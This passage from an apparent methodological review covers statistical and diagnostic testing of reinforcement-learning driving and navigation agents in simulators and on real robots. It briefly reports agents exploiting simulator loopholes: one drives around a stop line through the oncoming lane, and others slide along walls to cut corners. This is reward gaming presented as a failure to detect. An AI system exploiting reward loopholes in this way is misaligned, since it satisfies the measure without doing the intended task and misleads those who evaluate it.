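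All the margins in the constructed evaluation apply to one trained network. Suppose a team trains two more with new seeds, and the three score 76%, 81% and 86% in held-out layouts. The average is 81% and the standard deviation is 5 points. The 95% margin on the average is

margin = t × s / √N

where s is now the standard deviation between runs, N is the number of runs, and t is a multiplier that depends on N. Patterson and colleagues give t as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. Three runs therefore leave a margin of 12 points, and ten with the same standard deviation would leave about 4. If the ±4 that Xu and colleagues report is a standard deviation, the margin on their three-run average is about 10 points.

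These margins are in addition to the error from layouts. With ten runs and 50 layouts, the combined error is about 6 points in the constructed example.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such margins shrink with more runs. They trained eight algorithms 20 times each on eight simulated tasks, some of which involved reaching goals while avoiding hazards. The average margin was about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, then shrank only slowly. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed completely.

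A narrow interval from three runs can also be due to chance. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. The researchers could not have known this from those three runs alone.

Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem with DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of training runs turned out very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, and in the example they show of such a sample, most of the usual methods gave overly optimistic confidence intervals. About 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals, and 30 for an accurate average.

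### Summarising several runs

The best-known recommendations come from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Scores based on a few runs varied enough to change which algorithm appeared better.

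"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends three tools. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme results can't dominate. A performance profile plots the share of scores above each threshold, such as 50%, 80% or 95% success. The stratified bootstrap produces a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing runs at random within each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the summary each time. In the paper's tests, these intervals were too narrow with three runs and reliable with about ten.

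They also re-examined published comparisons on Procgen, the set of generated games, using ten runs per game. One method that its developers had presented as an improvement had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

Navigation requires two changes to these tools. First, the tester should redraw whole training runs and keep each run's results together, because the same network is usually tested in all the layouts and a bad one may do badly in all of them. The Atari experiments trained separate networks for each game, so runs could be redrawn game by game. Second, for a claim about new layouts, the tester should redraw the layouts as well, since the standard method treats the set of tasks as fixed.

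The interquartile mean can also hide the failures that matter most for safety. If one training run in ten produces a robot that drives into walls, that run's score is dropped with the rest of the lowest quarter. Patterson and colleagues object to the measure for this reason when the scores come from a single environment. They consider it most useful across sets of tasks that include some trivial or impossible ones. For a navigation agent, the ordinary mean, the worst run and a plot of every run are more informative.

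A team can also report how often training succeeds, as *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does with 50 runs. If all 50 succeed, the Wilson interval for the chance that a new run will succeed is 93% to 100%. The study also pairs runs by giving every variant of its method the same 50 seeds and averaging the seed-by-seed differences.

Many recent studies still rely on one training run per method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a robotics benchmark with hundreds of test sets but only one training seed and one evaluation seed per method. Saleem and Kim trained each version of their CARLA agent once and acknowledge that their significance tests cover only the error from sampling episodes. Such a study can show that one network drove well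 in new towns, but not that the method will reliably produce networks that do.

### Choosing the numbers

Rearranging the design-effect formula gives the number of held-out layouts needed for a chosen margin E:

L = (1.96 / E)² × p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/m]

To estimate a success rate of about 80% to within 5 points, when the correlation r between episodes in the same layout is 0.2, a team needs about 89 layouts with 5 episodes in each, 59 with 20, or 51 with 100. Going from 20 to 100 episodes per layout saves eight layouts but multiplies the total number of episodes by more than four. If a generator can produce layouts with little effort, running one episode in each of 246 layouts is the most efficient choice. With scanned buildings, 20 episodes in each is more sensible.

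A test whose margin equals the expected fall is not sensitive enough, because it would miss the fall about half the time. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of software editing, uses a stricter formula for paired tests, which gives the smallest true effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. For the paired pedestrian test with 50 layouts, the smallest such fall is 6.5 points, compared with a margin of about 4.

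Five runs are a reasonable minimum for a claim about a training method, and ten are better. If any of them fails badly, the team should plan for 20 to 30, because a few runs aren't enough to tell whether such failures happen 2% or 20% of the time.

If a team has only ten scanned buildings and can't get more, running more episodes won't make up for the shortage, but the team can publish the success rate in each building and limit its claim to those ten. If it has enough computing time, it can also rotate which buildings it holds out, as with the eight CARLA towns.

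## Finding out why the score fell

An agent can score lower on a test because it memorised its training layouts, but also because the new cases are impossible, harder for any agent, or broken by a fault in the simulator. The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Check that each failed case is solvable and that the simulator built it correctly.
2. Compare the agent's fall with a reference agent's.
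3. Sort the failures by type, such as hitting a wall, hitting a pedestrian or running out of time.
4. Change one feature of the failed cases at a time.
5. Remove the agent's inputs one at a time.

Fail2Drive, the driving benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, is a useful example because its routes come in pairs.

### Fail2Drive: the same road with one change

The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in CARLA's Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and goal. One uses standard CARLA content, and the other adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as a zebra walking across the road in place of the usual pedestrian. The researchers tested seven learned models, three times each.

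They report the success rate S and CARLA's driving score D (route completion reduced by penalties). A combined score, the harmonic mean, is high only if both are high:

combined score = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

*BLUE* (2026), a later driving study that uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the change within pairs:

change = 100 × (altered − unaltered) / unaltered

Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms across the seven models, or about 15 percentage points. Models with similar relative drops can lose different numbers of points. TCP fell from 39.1% to 31.4% and HiP-AD from 70.7% to 56.7%, so both lost about 20% of their success rate, but TCP lost 8 points and HiP-AD lost 14. When scores are low, even a small change in points is a large relative change. On routes with an unfamiliar obstacle to steer around, the combined score of the model UniAD rose by 84%, but only from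 about 7 to 13.

The next table therefore covers only the four strongest models.

| Alteration | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for unfamiliar behaviour | A fully blocked road, where the car must stop and wait | −53.6% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | A car parked at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop | An animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
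| Distraction that calls for no reaction | Roadworks in the opposite lane | −4.4% |

Most of the seven models learned by imitating an expert driver, not by reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent constantly encounters the results of its own mistakes in training and an imitator rarely does, so the two may fail differently. Fail2Drive is therefore weak evidence about how reinforcement-learning agents overfit, though it is good evidence that paired routes are a useful test design.

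### Impossible, broken or just harder

The rule-based expert's score fell by under 2%, which shows that nearly all the altered routes can be solved. If the expert had failed, that would have been much weaker evidence that the routes can't be solved. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested drivers on a road where a vending machine stuck out into the lane. The car always had room to pass, but the rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36. A team that relied on the expert to check whether the test could be solved would have thrown out a valid test. The paper instead measures the free width in each case and labels the case passable or blocked.

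Some test cases are broken. Of 23 objects the team wanted to place beside the road, seven passed every check beforehand but tipped over, rolled away or sank through the road once the simulator started. In another test, oncoming cars appeared so close together that they crashed into each other before the tested car arrived. The quickest way to find such faults is to watch recordings of a few failed episodes.

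CARLA also does not reproduce runs exactly. When Bulat and colleagues ran one case five times with the same traffic seed, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. A team should therefore run both routes of a pair several times before explaining the difference between them, and then apply the paired statistics described earlier.

Even in a valid pair, the unfamiliar route can be harder for reasons other than its unfamiliarity. In Fail2Drive, the partner route is an empty road when the original has a fully blocked road, a wall across the road or pedestrians walking along it. In the remaining class that requires unfamiliar behaviour, a pedestrian crosses beside roadworks, and the partner route has the roadworks but no pedestrian. The 53.6% fall therefore includes the effect of adding any task, familiar or not. A model that had never learned to stop for anything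 would show the same fall as one that stops only for familiar things. A third route at the same place, with a familiar reason to stop such as a red light, would distinguish these two models.

The pairs with unfamiliar obstacles are a fairer comparison because the partner route also has an obstacle to avoid. The 33.6% fall in these pairs is smaller, but it is better evidence that the models depended on what obstacles looked like in training.

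Some measures can also fall because the test is harder, even if the agent has not overfit. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) compares how agents perform against familiar and unfamiliar opponents, but leaves out overtaking because a new opponent may be faster and harder to pass.

### Sorting the failures

Each type of failure suggests a different cause and a different next test.

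| What happened | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a wall or fixed object | Unfamiliar geometry, or an object the agent fails to detect | The same layout without people, then with a familiar object in the same position |
| Hit a pedestrian | Reliance on people giving way | The same layout with the training pedestrians |
| Timed out standing still | Too much caution | The same gap, widened in steps |
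| Timed out while moving | Wandering, looping or overshooting the goal | A plot of the path, then the same case with a route supplied |

A single score can hide these differences or even rank agents in the wrong order. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on either side of a road and narrowed the gap between them until it closed. At the widths they labelled blocked, SimLingo, a model that drives from a camera, hit the cars in all 12 runs but had an average driving score of 52.2. The agents that stopped every time had averages between 37.8 and 40.6, because they completed less of the route.

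The researchers therefore record separately whether an agent attempts a gap and whether it gets through without contact. They also propose a measure that gives credit for stopping when stopping is right:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed cleanly + share of blocked cases in which the agent stops)

An agent that always stops has a decision accuracy of 0.5, and one that always goes has at most 0.5. BridgeDrive had the third-highest average driving score among the learned agents across three kinds of test, but its decision accuracy was only 0.26, and it never stopped at a blocked gap.

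*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) shows how breaking failures down by type can lead to a remedy. Collisions accounted for about 80% of SimLingo's failed routes on an ordinary benchmark. Its training recordings contained few near-collisions, though it often got into them when it drove itself. The team let the model drive, recorded what an expert would have done around its mistakes, and trained it further on those examples. On Fail2Drive, success rose from 55% to 63% on the altered routes and barely changed on the unaltered ones. On fully blocked roads, the retrained model slowed down and stopped where SimLingo often kept its speed.

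It also helps to find out whether an agent failed to detect the obstacle or failed to act on it. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain why its combined score fell by 69.5% on fully blocked roads. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road in one example but still planned to drive on at full speed. It often got the orientation of oddly parked cars wrong but sometimes steered round them anyway.

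### Changing one feature at a time

Once the tester knows which cases fail, removing or replacing single features can show what the agent relies on. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with roadworks, which in CARLA always include a large warning sign and a row of cones. Removing the sign cut TransFuser++'s combined score from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 without them, even though the sign still blocked its way and it was given the sign's position. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes when a particular object appeared, not when something blocked the lane.

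These results are striking, but they come from very few routes. With 100 pairs spread over 17 classes, each class has about six pairs, and each version of the roadworks has even fewer. A fall from 100 to 0 could come from one or two places. A team that finds such a fall should repeat the change at ten or more locations before redesigning anything.

The rest of the scene has to stay the same, including the space left for the car. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects so that each stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free. Six agents passed 12 of the objects cleanly in every run. An agent called TFv6 refused to pass the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs with each. Because all 14 objects left the same gap, its size can't explain the refusals.

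Changing a feature in steps gives more information than a single change. As the gap between the two parked cars narrowed, TFv6 began to refuse at about 2.8 metres, which was also where it could no longer get through cleanly. SimLingo needed almost 3.4 metres to pass cleanly but kept trying at every width. A test at 2.5 metres alone would have recorded both as failures.

### Removing inputs one at a time

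An agent may receive a camera image, a laser scan, the goal's direction and a planned route, and succeed by using only one of them. Removing each input in turn shows which ones it needs.

Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, trained a robot by reinforcement learning to reach a goal using a depth camera and a suggested path of 15 waypoints. To test what the policy had learned, they replaced one input at a time with zeros. Without the path, the robot still reached the goal by exploring. Without depth images, it followed the waypoints and succeeded mainly when the path was short and accurate. So the policy had learned two ways to navigate. They show this with plots of 100 journeys but give no success rates for this test.

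Replacing the depth image with zeros can give misleading results, because the agent never saw such an image in training. It may look like a wall touching the camera. If the agent stops, it may need the camera, or it may only be reacting to a strange input. Using a depth image from another episode, or degrading the input gradually, avoids some of this problem.

Haro and colleagues degraded the path by shifting its waypoints by up to 2 metres and adding detours. The robot's success rate was 87% with the best path and 83% with the bad one. An agent that never received a path also scored 83%. When given bad paths, a version trained only on perfect ones succeeded in 63% of trips of up to 10 metres and 5% of trips of 60 to 70 metres, compared with 89% and 70% for the full version. The version trained on perfect paths had overfitted to the quality of its directions, and a test in new layouts with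 perfect paths would probably have missed this.

Training again without the suspect input is the most reliable method, and the most demanding. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a driver on an overhead picture that included lane markings and a route from CARLA's planner. The driver usually kept to the planner's lane, even when the reward allowed another, and changed lanes where the planner did, which caused crashes on highways. The researchers concluded that it was probably ignoring the lane markings and steering by the route. When they trained it again with the route drawn only inside junctions, it learned to choose its own lane and had fewer of those crashes. But it sometimes took a wrong turn, so the full route had also been helping it navigate.

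### Looking at single decisions

If an agent gets stuck for no obvious reason, the tester can look at the probability it gives to each action. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, did this in a game where an agent explores generated dungeons, collects gold and looks for the stairs down. They put an agent trained by reinforcement learning on 10 dungeons into a new one, with gold directly above it and the stairs to its right. The agent gave a probability of 85% to moving left, away from the stairs, and 0.1% to moving up to the gold. It then got stuck in a passage. Its average score over ten attempts was 0.6.

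An agent trained on 40 dungeons, with a penalty on large network weights, averaged 503.9 in the same dungeon. Its opening choices were not good either, since it assigned only 1% probability to the gold and tended to move down. But it spread its choices more widely, so a poor first move did not leave it stuck.

High confidence in a bad move is a useful sign of overfitting. Most of the agents trained on 10 dungeons ended up scoring lower in new dungeons than an agent that moved at random, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. However, the comparison covers one dungeon that the researchers picked, and the two agents differed in both training set and method. A navigation team could take several layouts and compare the agent's action probabilities at the junctions where it went wrong with those at similar junctions in training.

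### Paired tests of reinforcement-learning drivers

The later Fail2Drive results from Zhong and colleagues don't fill the gap in evidence on reinforcement learning. They tested a method that normally has a reinforcement-learning stage, but left that stage out. BehaviorBench does provide a paired test, in which Distelzweig and colleagues ran self-play drivers in the same scenes with different traffic.

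In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the CaRL driver and four other planners on the same recorded street scenes with and without errors in how the car carried out its commands. "Jitter" is a new random error at every step, and "drift" is an error that lasts about half a second. They also tested the planners in San Francisco and four German cities, all outside the training data. Other road users replay their recorded movements. Scores run from 0 to 100.

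| Planner | Ordinary test | Strong jitter | Strong drift | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 |
| PDM (rules) | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| Replayed human driver | 96.4 | – | – | 90.7 |

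The jitter and drift columns are paired with the ordinary test, so the errors caused the drops in score there. CaRL lost at most 7 points, while the others lost between 16 and 42, so CaRL clearly did not depend on its commands being carried out exactly. Like sticky actions, though, this test does not show whether a driver has memorised its streets.

The last column is not a paired comparison, because a new city changes the roads, the crowds and the local driving style together. CaRL lost 21 points there and PDM lost 45, so the new scenes may be harder for any planner. The replayed human lost only 6, partly because Canevaro and colleagues had removed scenes in which the replayed driver crashed, left the road or made too little progress. They also loosened several scoring limits for the new cities, since the human would have scored about 65 under the usual ones.

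CaRL and PDM both avoided causing a collision in 89% of the new scenes, but CaRL covered 83% of the distance that the human driver did, and PDM covered 50%. PDM's low score comes largely from getting stuck, so its 45-point fall is a poor measure of how hard the scenes were for a planner that can get past obstacles. Training CaRL in some of the German cities and testing it in the same cities would show how much of its 21-point fall comes from unfamiliar places.

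### When the score does not fall

A test that shows no gap needs the same scrutiny. Apart from real generalisation, there are four common explanations:

| Explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent is weak everywhere | Compare its training score with the reference agent's |
| The test is too easy | Run a random agent and a very simple scripted one |
| Test contexts leaked into training or development | Build a few new cases from another source and see whether the score drops |
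| A supplied route planner does the hard part | Remove the route, or make it worse |

The 2017 CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning, for example, performed poorly everywhere. Its score was already so low in the training town that it could not fall much further in a new one.

CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right, shows how easy a test can be. Kanagawa and Kaneko found that a program that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right and jumping right finished about 62% of levels. The small network that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels solved 67% of unseen ones, only about five percentage points more. In navigation, the equivalent of the random program is a robot that heads straight for the goal and turns when something blocks it. If such a robot succeeds in most of the test layouts, the test needs more dead ends.

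If leakage is possible, the flipped-reward test can show whether the network is able to memorise that many layouts. The measure may also fail to detect the skill being tested, as reward did in the maze experiments with the two-path test.

The route planner is probably the easiest explanation to overlook. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a driving agent on recordings from Towns 1 and 2, then tested it in another town on a curved road with several lanes, a kind of road that neither training town has. The agent was alone on the road, and Kieto observed the result without measuring a success rate.

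Kieto does not establish the cause. The driver may have learned to follow roads from what its camera and laser scanner detect nearby, since none of its inputs gives its position on the map. But in every town it also receives 25 waypoints along the centre of the lane, taken from the simulator's map. A driver that only followed these waypoints would perform just as well on an empty road.

Kieto proposes to test this by removing the waypoints from the driver's input, or by making them noisy or late. The simulator also drew the waypoints as green dots on the road, where the camera could see them, so the dots would have to be removed too. Otherwise, the driver could still follow them.

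## What the tests say about real traffic

A held-out test in a simulator measures how well an agent handles new layouts, routes or traffic in that simulator. Applying the result to real streets takes several more steps, each with its own assumptions.

| Where the agent drives | What is new | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out layouts, same simulator | The roads or rooms | Whether the agent relies on this simulator's physics, traffic or scoring |
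| Another simulator | Vehicle dynamics, traffic model, scoring rules | Whether it can work with real sensors and motors |
| Closed course | Real sensors, motors and delays | How people react when they aren't part of a test |
| Public roads | Ordinary people, and rare events at their natural frequency | How it would do in other cities or after a software change |

If a team skips a step, a failure on a public road could come from the camera, the brakes, the people or all three.

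### Another simulator: GigaFlow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, took the second step with a driving policy trained in the GigaFlow simulator. The policy learned by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It trained on 128 variants of eight CARLA maps, made by stretching, skewing and mirroring the originals. Up to 5% of the simulated vehicles were occasionally blind to the others, and up to 10% braked suddenly for no reason, to discourage the policy from relying on other drivers.

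The team then tested the policy zero-shot on three outside benchmarks. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | GigaFlow policy | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Each rival had been built or trained for its own benchmark. The benchmarks also score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights and rewards progress. The policy's high scores on all three are good evidence that it had not overfitted to its own simulator's physics or reward.

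The CARLA result is weaker evidence about new layouts, because the policy had trained on distorted copies of CARLA's maps. nuPlan and Waymax provide new layouts from recordings of real cities, including Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Vehicle positions and traffic light states also come from real sensor data, including its errors, so these tests cover a little of the third step.

None of the three tests includes human reactions. The cars around the policy in nuPlan and Waymax braked according to versions of IDM, a formula, although the paper's abstract describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". The recordings determined where those cars started and, in Waymax, which path they took. The nuPlan benchmark is also fairly easy. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions can get a competitive score there.

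Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision on these two benchmarks. They judged that the policy caused, and could have avoided, only five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. They attribute the rest to IDM cars that swerved into the policy's car or to scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. They blame the policy for none of the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The team may have been lenient in judging its own agent, but it released the videos.

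Even a perfect score on Waymax would be weak evidence of how often a car crashes. Each scene lasts eight seconds and covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 add up to less than about 4,400 km. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so an ordinary driver would very probably drive that far without one.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

The team also ran a much longer test in GigaFlow. The policy averaged over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. That is more than three times the distance between police-reported crashes for US drivers, and the simulated count includes minor contacts that nobody would report to the police.

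However, the 3 million km were driven in much easier conditions than real traffic. The same policy drove all 50 cars in each scene, with settings that put safety first. The researchers also removed the random errors that had affected the cars' movements in training, replaced the erratic traffic lights with CARLA's regular ones, and made each driver perceive its own car as slightly larger than it was, which added a small safety margin.

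In BehaviorBench, a self-play agent caused about eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among copies of itself. GigaFlow is a different agent with more varied training, so its collisions may not rise by the same factor, but we should not expect it to reach 3 million km among cars that it does not control.

The way GigaFlow's pedestrians move is a further limitation. *SHRED* (2026), which also trains road users by self-play, points out that every road user in GigaFlow has the same vehicle dynamics. A GigaFlow pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car and cannot sidestep or turn on the spot. SHRED gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals.

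Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all of their work in simulation. They write that they cannot make claims about the physical world until there are methods for transferring such policies to it.

### The same method with different rules

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by a team at the University of Tartu, also used GigaFlow's method, with some changes. The team's two policies, trained on the map of Tartu, scored between 17 and 30 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where GigaFlow's policy scored between 92 and 99. The team watched recordings of the failures and found several causes.

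One was vehicle dynamics. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. The team fixed this by multiplying every steering and acceleration command in training by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which the policy could not observe. A test on held-out streets in the original simulator would not have revealed the problem, because cars there always responded the same way.

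Another cause was a difference in red-light rules. The Tartu simulator penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole: the simulated stop line covered only the agent's own lane, so the agent drove around it through the oncoming lane. This is overfitting to the simulator's reward. The same manoeuvre would work at every junction in the simulator, including those not seen in training, so testing on held-out layouts would not expose it.

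Layout probably mattered too. The policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns, and the team suggests that their training hadn't included such turns. GigaFlow, by contrast, had trained on CARLA's own maps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, because the Tartu networks were also about ten times smaller and trained on far less driving (57 and 630 years).

The low scores also make the better of the two policies look more dangerous than it was, since it hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GigaFlow's policy did. Testers have to sort an agent's failures by cause in the second simulator, as in the first, because some may come from a mismatch in the rules.

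### Adding real sensors

The GigaFlow and Tartu policies both receive a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A real car has to estimate these from cameras or laser scanners, and will sometimes miss a cyclist or detect one who isn't there.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes one way to train a policy that drives from images. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with exact information about the scene. A student policy that receives only images then learns to imitate the teacher while driving in self-play. After its perception was lightly adapted, the student also drove robustly from real-world observations. This addresses the sensor assumption but does not show how people would respond to the car.

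### Do simulated rankings hold on a real robot?

A simulated test can be useful even if its scores are too high, as long as the agents that do better in simulation also do better in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) checked this for indoor navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They trained nine agents by reinforcement learning in 72 scanned buildings, with different sensors and simulator settings. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three arrangements, and scanned each arrangement to make a digital copy. Every agent drove the same routes in the real room and in the copies, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones.

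The researchers used correlation to measure agreement between the agents' simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Simulator settings | Correlation for success rate | Correlation for SPL |
|---|---|---|
| As in a 2019 navigation competition | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| After tuning | 0.84 | 0.88 |

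With the competition's settings, nearly every agent succeeded in almost all simulated episodes, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. One reason was that the simulator let agents slide along a wall after hitting it, and they had learned to cut corners this way. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Like the loophole at Tartu's stop lines, sliding worked in every simulated building, so testing in new simulated buildings would not have revealed the problem.

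Switching off the sliding and leaving out the simulated movement errors gave the best agreement. SPL then ranked five of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from nine.

The 0.84 correlation comes from only nine agents, and its usual approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The researchers also chose the settings by trying 22 combinations on those same agents in the same room. The figure is therefore a tuning score, and confirming it would take new agents or a new room.

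Their published results allow a partial check, because they also list each agent's SPL in other scanned buildings. Those scores correlate with SPL on the robot at about 0.74 with sliding switched on, but only about 0.24 with it switched off. So switching sliding off improved predictions of real-world SPL from the simulated copy of the room, but did not improve predictions from other simulated buildings. With nine agents, this could be chance. Still, a held-out test usually takes place in other buildings, and the high correlations in the table apply only to an exact copy of the place where the robot will drive.

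A high correlation also doesn't mean the simulated and real scores agree. If three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated episodes and in 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1. The simulator ranks the agents correctly but overstates each success rate by 40 percentage points.

The more recent *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a set of simulated environments and tests for robots, reported closer agreement on a different task, picking up objects. Its simulated scores had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tests. Correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real tests. A robot arm picking up an object doesn't have to predict how people will move, so this result can't be carried over to navigation among people.

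Even a reliable ranking may not distinguish between agents with similar scores. For example, two of Xu and colleagues' obstacle-course policies tied in simulation but performed differently in the few trials on the physical robot.

### One policy on a simulated and a real track

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*, Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020) tested a single policy both in simulation and on a physical track. They used Duckietown, a model town where small, cheap robots follow lanes using one camera. They trained the policy in simulation on a fairly complicated map, then started it from 50 random positions on each of three other simulated maps, and from 50 on a physical track with the same layout as the first. A run succeeded if the robot completed a lap.

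| Track | Successful laps |
|---|---|
| Simulated map 1 | 76% |
| Simulated map 2 | 98% |
| Simulated map 3 | 82% |
| Physical copy of map 1 | 96% |

The robot did 20 points better on the physical track than on a simulated copy of it. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the choice of starting positions is unlikely to explain all of it. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the two tests had different time limits. The result shows that a simulated score can underestimate real performance as well as overestimate it.

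Preprocessing the images probably helped the policy transfer to the real track. The software cropped out everything above the horizon and kept only the yellow and white of the lane markings, which removed most of the differences between a real room and a simulated one before the images reached the network. The policy also worked with fewer commands per lap, about 700 on the real track compared with about 2,500 in simulation. The robot drove about as well when the researchers changed the lighting and its speed.

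This is good evidence that a policy can follow lanes on a real track it did not train on, but there was only one such track and the task involved no traffic. A closed course for full-sized cars can include pedestrians, but these will be dummies or staff who know what is about to happen. The assumption about human reactions therefore goes untested until the car meets people who are not part of the test.

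### Why rare events need so many miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a failure, such as a death. The number of failure-free miles needed to show this reliability with confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

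Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is unlikely to be worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate similar to theirs to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

More common events need fewer miles:

| Event | Rate for US drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles without one, for 95% confidence |
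|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A typical simulated test falls far short of even the last row. An agent that completes 1,000 held-out episodes of 200 metres each without a collision has driven only 124 miles. By the same formula, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent collides less than once every 41 miles or so. Human drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles. A car that crashed a thousand times as often would still have a good chance of passing this test.

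Simulating more miles is easy. At the speed Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report, GigaFlow could cover 275 million miles in about 61 hours. But the result would be a death rate for GigaFlow's world, where dangerous situations occur as often as the program creates them. A simplified formula separates what a simulator can measure from what it can't:

crashes per mile = Σ fₖ × pₖ

Here fₖ is the number of times per mile that the car meets situation k, and pₖ is the probability that it crashes when it does. A held-out test estimates pₖ for the situations it contains, but the frequencies fₖ have to come from real roads.

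Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles, and the agent hits the pedestrian in 1% of such episodes. This situation adds one collision per million miles. If the true frequency is once every 1,000 miles, it adds ten. If the simulator contains no parked vans, the estimate leaves out these collisions, however many miles the agent drives there.

This makes failures more informative than successes. If an agent hits pedestrians in 10% of valid test episodes where the collision was avoidable, it has a serious fault and should be kept off real roads, however often such episodes occur there. If an agent never hits anyone, the test shows only that pₖ is small for the situations tested and for pedestrians as the simulator models them.

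Comparing designs is also much faster in simulation. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours of supervised runs on the robot for a comparison that took under a minute in the simulator. A team with twenty candidate designs can use the simulator to discard most of them, provided that it has first checked the simulator's rankings against some real trials.

### Scenarios from accident records

Tests can focus on situations in which people have been hurt. Pusse and Klusch, in *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars*, built such a test from an analysis of several thousand car-pedestrian accidents in Germany. It has nine scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing from the right, hidden by a parked vehicle. The researchers varied the pedestrian's speed and distance to produce about 38,000 scenes in a virtual copy of Saarbrücken.

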